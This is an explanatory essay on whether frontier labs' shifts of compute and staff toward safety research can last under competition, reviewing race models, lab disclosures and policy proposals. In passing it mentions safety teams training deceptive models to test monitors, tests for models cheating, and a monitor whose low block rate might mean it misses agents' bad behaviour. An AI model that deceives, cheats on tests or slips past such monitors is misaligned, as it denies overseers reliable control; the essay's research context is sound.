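# Can a Shift of Compute and Talent from AI Capabilities to Safety Survive Competition?

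## What moving compute and staff to safety means, and how to judge whether it works

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Each lab must divide its chips and researchers among capability research, which makes models able to do more, safety research, which makes models less likely to cause serious harm, and serving customers who pay to use existing models.

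A reallocation moves chips, people or money from capability research to safety research. For a single company, this is an ordinary management decision. The difficulty is that rivals that don't do the same can use the time to get ahead.

### What the chips and the people do

Compute means chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of it at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that this equals 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute. During 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

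Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI didn't release.

Safety research uses chips in much the same way. A team might train a small model to deceive and then check whether a monitor catches it, or run thousands of tests to see whether a new model cheats. The economist Li Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same hardware, so capacity used for one is unavailable to the others.

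People can mostly move between capabilities and safety work too. Writing code and running experiments are two of the main things researchers do at OpenAI, and safety researchers do both. The skills don't carry over perfectly, but someone who can find out why a training run went wrong is useful in either kind of work.

Staff and compute are also less useful without each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Halving compute alone cuts progress by about 27 percent, halving labor alone cuts it by about 32 percent, and halving both cuts it by half. A lab that moves staff to safety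 but not compute has therefore moved less than it seems. Labor in this formula includes work by AI agents, which run on the lab's chips, so moving compute and moving staff are becoming harder to distinguish.

### How much goes to safety now

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's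 caveat that compute is also an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research relies more on people than on chips.

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, and 6 percent of that half went to safety, safety got roughly $300 million for the quarter. Anthropic's real split may well differ, and the 6 percent comes from one week in July, which is thin evidence for a whole quarter.

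OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (August 2026). Because that figure applies to only some of OpenAI's work, comparing it with Anthropic's 6 percent does not show that OpenAI spends three times as much.

The available count of safety staff comes from outside the AI companies. The London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. The count could be too high because Glass.ai included bug hunters and fellows on temporary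 contracts, or too low because it must have missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none of them offered a better one.

Some other figures could be mistaken for data. In Gan's model, labs start with 50 percent of their compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety, but both figures are assumptions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample disclosure, with figures made up to show the format, in which 64 percent of a lab's compute goes to capability research and 4 percent to research with minimal effect on capability. The paper's definitions matter more than its figures, because they count anything that makes models more capable at all as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Under a looser rule, a lab could raise its safety share without moving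 any compute, by relabeling work that does both, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably.

### A lab's own choice, an agreement, or a law

A lab can shift resources because its executives decide to. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems. It has kept the practice, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) it reports pausing training or holding back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Executives don't need anyone's permission to make a decision like this, and nobody outside the company can stop them from reversing it.

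Labs can also agree to shift together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), unilaterally commits the company to admitting outside evaluators but leaves limits on the rate of progress to industry-wide coordination. He adds that some forms of that coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The closest to such an agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and, as Gan notes, does not address how fast labs develop AI.

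The remaining route is law. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor to check the figures. Labs would first report this in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later through a channel with real liability for false reports. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go further and require minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers.

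A minimum safety share does not determine where the compute comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from capability research with taking it from customers. If it comes from customers, capability arrives on the same dates as before, so a lab could fully meet the minimum without slowing down.

### Why a shift might not survive competition

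In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the others do. The same argument applies to moving compute and staff to safety.

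1. The reward for being first is unchanged. Customers and investors still favor the lab with the best model, whatever one of its rivals does with its chips.
2. A lab that shifts alone bears the cost alone. Its next model comes later, or is weaker than it would have been.
3. Rivals leave their own chips and people on capability research, so they keep their lead or extend it.
4. The lab that shifted loses business and staff to them, and its executives come under pressure to shift back.

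If all four premises hold, a reallocation by one lab is temporary, and while it lasts it does little to slow other labs. The argument depends most on the first premise, that being first is rewarded. Without that reward, a rival's lead no longer hurts a lab, which is why so many proposals try to change the reward or bind every lab at once.

There is some evidence for the fourth. In December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that around that time, those who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this and said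 that long-term research still took most of the company's compute. The episode shows how quickly a rival's release can change who gets compute, although the projects that lost out were ones like video generation rather than safety work.

### Why it might

The first objection to the argument is that labs share the danger. In Gan's model of the race, a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what every lab stands to gain, so even a purely selfish lab has a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because with three similar labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but keeps all of its head start.

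Safety work may also help a lab compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers. And once a lab publishes a safety technique, its rivals can use it too. If this is right, the second and fourth premises fail, since the lab that shifts gains staff and business. But Amodei has a stake in this claim, and the evidence is Amodei's own experience of recruiting. Amodei also grants that the race to the bottom is "very real".

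The shift may also slow capability progress too little to matter. Suppose a lab doubles the safety share of its research compute from 6 to 12 percent, taking all of the increase from capability research. Capability compute falls by about 6 percent. Under Greenblatt's formula, if no staff move, progress slows by about 3 percent, so a year's worth takes about eleven days longer. A delay that short seems unlikely to make a lab lose its place.

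A shift that sets a lab back so little also hardly slows the frontier, so any good it does has to come from what the safety researchers find out. In Dean and Larsen's example of a real slowdown, capability research drops from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute, and most of the freed chips go to customers. By the same formula, progress then falls by about 40 percent. A lab that did this alone would be in the position the four premises describe.

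### Three tests

The first test is whether the shift lasts. Checking this requires repeating the same measurement, with the same definition of safety work, over months in which rivals release strong models. Anthropic says that it will publish its figures regularly, and that it would expect them to change if labs coordinated on pace.

The second question is whether the frontier as a whole slows, or becomes safer relative to its capability. Its pace can be measured roughly. The research organization METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Similar measurements at every lab, before and after a shift, would show whether the frontier had slowed, but they would depend on access. In METR's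 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

Safety relative to capability is harder to measure. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's AI agents. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses much of their bad behavior.

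The third question is whether total risk falls, meaning the chance of a catastrophe at any lab, including the labs that changed nothing. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so every answer rests on a model or a judgment. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer with models that are already dangerous, so total risk may not fall.

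### A shift that lasts while total risk rises

A shift can pass one test and fail another, as this example of two imaginary labs shows. Lab A decides whether to shift resources to safety, and Lab B decides whether to speed up. Each lab's payoff covers what that lab cares about, such as revenue, staff and its own share of the danger. The last number in each cell is the chance of a catastrophe at either lab. All the numbers are invented.

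| | Lab B keeps its pace | Lab B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps its current split** | A gets 10, B gets 10; total risk 19% | A gets 8, B gets 9; total risk 24% |
| **Lab A shifts to safety** | A gets 12, B gets 10; total risk 15% | A gets 11, B gets 12; total risk 21% |

Before either lab changes course, each carries a 10 percent risk, or 19 percent together if the risks are independent. Lab A does better by shifting to safety whatever B does, because the example assumes Amodei is right that safety attracts customers and staff. The shift cuts A's own risk to 6 percent, but it also gives B an opening to lead the market. B had nothing to gain from speeding up while A kept pace, but now it does better by speeding up (12 against 10), which raises its own risk to 16 percent.

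The two labs end in the bottom right cell. A gets 11 there and would get 8 by shifting back, so the shift lasts. Both labs are better off than when they started, but total risk has risen from 19 to 21 percent, and the frontier, which B now sets, is moving faster.

The same table can represent the four-premise argument. If safety attracts nobody and A's payoffs in the bottom row are 9 and 7 instead of 12 and 11, A does better by keeping its old split whatever B does, and any shift it makes will not last.

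Lab B's response here is an assumption. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up when one lab holds back, depending on how large the prize for leading is compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who leads. The size of the response matters as much as its direction. If speeding up raised B's own risk only to 13 percent, total risk in the bottom right cell would be about 18 percent, and A's shift would have made the world slightly safer.

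## Race models: what happens when one lab shifts alone

The example above assumed Lab B's response to Lab A's shift. Economists and game theorists have built models that derive the response from each lab's goals. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can do better by changing only its own. The models' results differ, mostly because of a few assumptions about the race. Comparing them is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but the models don't forecast what OpenAI or Google will do.

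### Buying speed with safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much it minds losing, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

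Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and e = 1. The stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.4 without losing, because the weaker team could then at best tie, and only by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the stronger team alone raises its safety level to 0.6, its score falls to 0.9, and the weaker team can win with any safety level below 0.2. The chance of disaster then rises above 80 percent, because only the winner's precautions affect the risk in this model.

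More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to cut precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. However, when enmity is low and capability has little effect on who wins, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. When capability has a large effect and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut precautions.

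The result about knowledge also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a rule that lets luck affect who wins. In its model of two competing states, a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

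Under public knowledge, states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high, meaning that small leads decide the winner. They expect m to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and low when success depends on searching through many ideas. Frontier AI has some of both. If labs published how they divide their compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, labs that are far apart could compete less, but labs that are nearly level could cut safety.

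### The price of one more month

Gan's model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research. At a share of 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

With Gan's numbers, delay lowers the risk because the safety knowledge that labs gain outweighs the extra time with dangerous models. The model measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up month by month. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. The value of a month, V, is how much H falls if every lab takes one month longer, so a V of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01.

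The rest of the calculation needs four symbols:

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. It is what a lab loses by receiving the same payoff a month later.
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest, 0.075. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08, and a one-year head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner, here 0.5. The labs keep the other half whoever wins, as long as there is no catastrophe.

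Consider a lab that is level with its two rivals and is deciding whether to take one more month.

1. Discounting costs it 0.25 percent of its payoff.
2. Its chance of winning the prize falls. This costs κ(N − 1)π/N, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3, or 2.5 percent.
3. The danger falls, but only by a third of V, because the other two labs keep going at their old speed.

The lab accepts the month only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent. Multiplying both sides by N gives the general condition:

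V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

Gan rounds this hurdle to 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, every lab takes the extra month, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes and the danger falls by the full V. The only remaining loss is from discounting, so the condition is V ≥ r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month of delay as it would under a common rule.

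Most of the higher hurdle comes from κ, which Gan did not measure. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then picked the κ that would make them choose that share. The 8.3 percent is therefore how strong the incentives to race must be to explain a race at that speed, given everything else in the model.

### One lab holds back

The common rule that suits the labs best is close to a pause. It cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. Gan also works out what happens when only one lab holds back and the other two respond as suits them best:

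| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all labs are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. The fraction is close to a third because each lab contributes a third of the danger in the model. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the lab near zero would still have cut the risk from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last four points of the reduction.

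The assumption that each lab contributes its own share of the risk matters a great deal. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the risk depends only on the least restrained competitor. Under that assumption, one lab's restraint removes no risk while any rival stays at the old level, and only lowers the careful lab's chance of winning.

A rough calculation with the figures above and the payoff formula in Gan's model shows the lab near zero finishing about four years after its rivals, with its chance of winning the prize falling from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the world is safer, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. The lab could raise its own payoff by nearly half by going back to 50 percent, so a shift that large is unlikely to last.

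The lab that stops at 10 percent, by contrast, finishes about ten months behind and still has about a 19 percent chance of the prize. The lower danger nearly makes up for the rest, so its payoff is within a few percent of what it got by racing, and it would gain only a little by going back. This makes moderate shifts look more viable than the four-premise argument suggests. However, the formula counts only what a lab has at the end of the takeoff period. It leaves out revenue along the way, and falling behind on revenue was the kind of pressure behind OpenAI's "code red".

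### Why rivals may slow down or speed up

When one lab holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win. This gives the rival a reason to be more careful, because it now has more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more labs, it can also give the rival a stronger reason to speed up, because extra speed changes a lab's chances of winning most when those chances are near one half.

The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. Gan finds that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of labs. They speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three labs and 15 with five.

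In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times what each lab keeps, so if one of three labs slows down slightly, its rivals barely respond. If it slows down a lot, each rival's chance of winning rises toward one half. Near that point, a higher chance of winning no longer makes speed more useful, and the rivals become more cautious. If the prize were only twice what each lab keeps, a small shift to safety by one lab would make the others race harder.

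Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about how rivals would respond. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Much depends on whether the commitment is convincing, because a decision that executives can reverse next quarter gives rivals little reason to change their plans.

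### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose the numbers by judgment. The discount rate, the size of the prize and the doubling of compute every six months are also assumptions. In the model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so no lab can adjust its share after seeing what its rivals do.

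In the model, no value of κ makes labs settle on 50 percent if a takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so labs have more reason to hurry through it.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent rather than 75, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is 6.9 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points rather than 69. Gan does not recalculate the effect of one lab's restraint for this case. If the rivals stayed at 50 percent, a lab that adopted the common rule's research share on its own would cut the risk from 25 to between 18 and 19 percent.

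The case that the reward for being first drives the race is weaker if the risk is 25 percent rather than 75 percent. To explain the assumed speed, a one-year head start must multiply a lab's odds of winning by 2.5 at 75 percent risk, but only by about 1.1 at 25 percent. Removing the reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule in the high-risk case, and 69 percent in the low-risk case. If labs first have to count all the danger they add, removing the reward closes only 39 and 20 percent of the gap, respectively. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent should therefore expect less from proposals that only shrink the reward.

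### More labs or fewer

A lab that shifts far enough may drop out of the race, leaving fewer competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect this to help, because when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, which makes development faster and catastrophe more likely. In Gan's main case, two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent risk. The figures are 50 and 75 percent for three labs, and 95 and 81 percent for four.

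Polborn, by contrast, finds that once there are at least two competitors, adding more weakens the incentive to be reckless. The gain from being slightly more reckless than everyone else is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain shrinks because a small edge is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. When competitors fear a catastrophe much more than they value winning, the danger is greatest with two of them, so if one of three labs quits, the remaining two become more reckless. These results do agree that a single developer would be more careful than two.

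### When shared danger does not deter

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, as UChicago Harris reports it, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the same point with simple algebra. Two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the winner takes everything, and each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Deployment then gives each player an expected loss of 200 from catastrophe.

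- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × the AI's value − 200 − 10.
- Letting the other player deploy first is worth −200.

The 200 appears in both lines, so it has no effect on the choice. A player does better by going first whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but going first has positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two numbers the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the upper number rises to 512.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so the region widens and no player is deterred from going first.

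The 200 cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. In Gan's model, holding back does reduce it, because the careful lab contributes less to the danger. The "suicide region" therefore describes the last days before a deployment better than the years in which labs decide how to divide their chips between capabilities and safety. Tan draws a similar distinction between a race already under way and a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

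Tan also looks at a player who believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 70 percent. It now loses 300 instead of 200 by letting the rival go first. With these numbers, it would deploy first even if the AI were commercially worthless. A shift to safety may therefore not calm the race, because a lab that becomes safer, or thinks it has, gains another reason to deploy first. If the lab is right that it is safer than its rival, its lead lowers the risk, but two rival labs can each believe this and can't both be right.

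A player's choice also depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries for which catastrophe can be worse than losing to a rival. A country's best response is to pause if the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse catastrophe is than losing. Below that threshold, a country may still prefer that both pause, but race for fear that the other will take advantage.

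### When holding back can last

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety line rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the line. Once the more capable firm is above it, a catastrophe can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing along the line at speed g.

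The outcome depends on three more quantities. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The effective hazard, λ, measures how dangerous it is to race from the safety line.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by racing away.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, permanent racing and pacing are both equilibria.
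- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. For two firms level on the safety line, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing together about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.345 if it races from the start, so it races. If the rival would instead start pacing once it had caught up, the same slowdown would last. The two cases differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do, with the same danger and profits in both.

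Above the upper limit, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more to it than the lead it gives up. This result is the strongest support in these models for one lab acting alone, but it covers only a temporary slowdown and depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far above the safety line, the leader loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races on.

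A slowdown by the firm in second place removes no danger, because only the more capable firm's position creates it. The slowdown can even do harm, since a leader willing to pause until its rival caught up would have to wait longer. By this reasoning, a trailing lab that moves its chips from capability to safety makes the leader less willing to stop.

Even a trailing lab's shift could change how the leader behaves if the lab's research sped up safety progress and rivals could use the results. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 wherever capability is above the line. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the two limits to 0.4 and 0.8, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium. Their model treats g as fixed, though, so it doesn't cover a lab raising g through its own research.

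Both firms in this model also agree on how dangerous the race is. Real labs disagree, and one that thinks the danger is low will race where a more worried one would wait. RAND, the American research organization, reaches a related conclusion from its own race model: incentives will favor acceleration until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means each side knows the risks and knows that the other side knows them too.

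### Progress that rivals can't see

Labs often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between building an AI model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new model. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for the length of the delay. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

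Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low, and can survive any delay if the hazard is high enough. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short, and how short depends on the hazard. With the same profit numbers and a constant hazard above the line, raising that hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay that pacing can survive.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more knowledge made the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so all a team can learn is how much safety it must give up to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that breaks away. Expecting that response keeps each firm from trying. For a slowdown to last, rivals need to see how fast a lab is moving now, and soon enough to respond.

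Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a lab, such as METR's, could shorten or remove the delay. That works only if the other labs learn what the evaluators find, which redactions like Anthropic's in October could prevent.

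## Race models: what happens when every lab spends more on safety

If every lab moves compute to safety at the same time, no lab falls behind by doing so. A legal minimum for the share of compute spent on safety would aim to make labs shift together, and it would remove the main objection to one lab shifting alone, which is that it would fall behind. But labs would still choose their own speed, and labs that face less danger have less reason to go slowly.

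### Safer cars and faster drivers

Offsetting means racing faster because better safety has made speed less dangerous, which cancels part of the safety gain. The idea comes from road safety. In 1968 the US government issued 29 safety standards for new cars, covering features such as seat belts. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety for speed, and concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths overall.

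Later evidence is mixed. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention that traces the idea's origins, calls Peltzman's result erroneous. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every US jurisdiction and found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, although by much less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. By contrast, *On the Road Again*, a study of car insurance, cites several papers that confirmed Peltzman's effect. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men, but not women, cycled faster when wearing a helmet, and another in which helmets did not affect speed.

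Risk compensation seems to be larger in actual races than on ordinary roads. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports especially strong evidence from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. An ordinary driver gains a few minutes by speeding, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster can greatly improve their chance of winning. AI labs are more like racing drivers, so the weak evidence for risk compensation on ordinary roads is only limited reassurance.

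### A higher safety share at every lab

Gan tests this case by fixing the safety share at every lab and letting the labs choose how much compute to put into capability research. The table adds two columns calculated from the model's formulas, one for the compute left for customers and one for the risk if labs had kept their old research share of 50 percent.

| Safety share | Research share labs choose | Left for customers | Risk if research stays at 50% | Risk when labs choose their speed | Risk under a common rule on speed |
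|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | about 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | about 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs speed up because the benefit they require from one more month of delay stays at 8.3 percent. More safety research leaves less danger for an extra month to remove, so labs go faster until an extra month would again provide that benefit. At a 25 percent safety share, they run out of compute before reaching that point. The takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 16.

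Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, but the higher safety share still lowers risk by 21 points, to 53.6 percent. That is still a terrible level of risk. A speed rule shared by all labs would have lowered it by 69 points, even with the safety share left at 5 percent.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to the speed rule, because the rule is close to a pause. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent. A fivefold increase in safety research reduces the risk by nearly as much.

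The customer column shows that, surprisingly, the extra safety compute comes from customers rather than from capability research. Capability research also takes compute from customers, who have none left when the safety share reaches 25 percent. No real lab could go without customers for long, but Gan's model allows it because it leaves out revenue during the takeoff period. Labs that need the revenue couldn't speed up as much, so they would probably lose less of the gain.

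The timing of safety spending matters too. In a companion model of a single lab whose speed is fixed, Gan compares two plans that reduce service to customers by the same amount. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. Starting at 25.8 percent and dropping back to 5 percent after about a year lowers it to 52.1 percent. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, and customers give up less early on because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models.

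In Gan's main case, once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, customers lose less if the compute for safety comes from that research than if it comes from the compute that serves them. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could still be below 64 percent.

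### Better safety techniques

Labs could also get more out of the same safety budget. Gan keeps every lab's safety share at 5 percent and makes safety research more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Research share labs choose | Risk at the old speed | Risk when labs choose their speed | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
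| 2 times | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

The share given back drops in the last row because labs already use all their remaining compute for capability research and can't speed up any further. Labs also race harder when safety research is less productive, because waiting then adds less safety. At three quarters of the original productivity, it adds so little that labs again go to 95 percent, and the risk is 89 percent.

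Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built an earlier model of this problem in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it with an imagined breakthrough that lets every company align many of its AI systems at little cost. In this example, deployed systems are as risky as before within a few years, because each company has used the breakthrough to build more powerful ones.

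A company can't use extra safety to go faster once it reaches the model's "performance boundary", where more performance is prohibitively expensive, so better safety techniques reduce the risk there. They may therefore help most when companies are reckless, since reckless companies are already going as fast as they can. Companies that hold back for safety's sake can still speed up, and a small improvement in techniques may tempt them to, so only a large improvement is sure to help.

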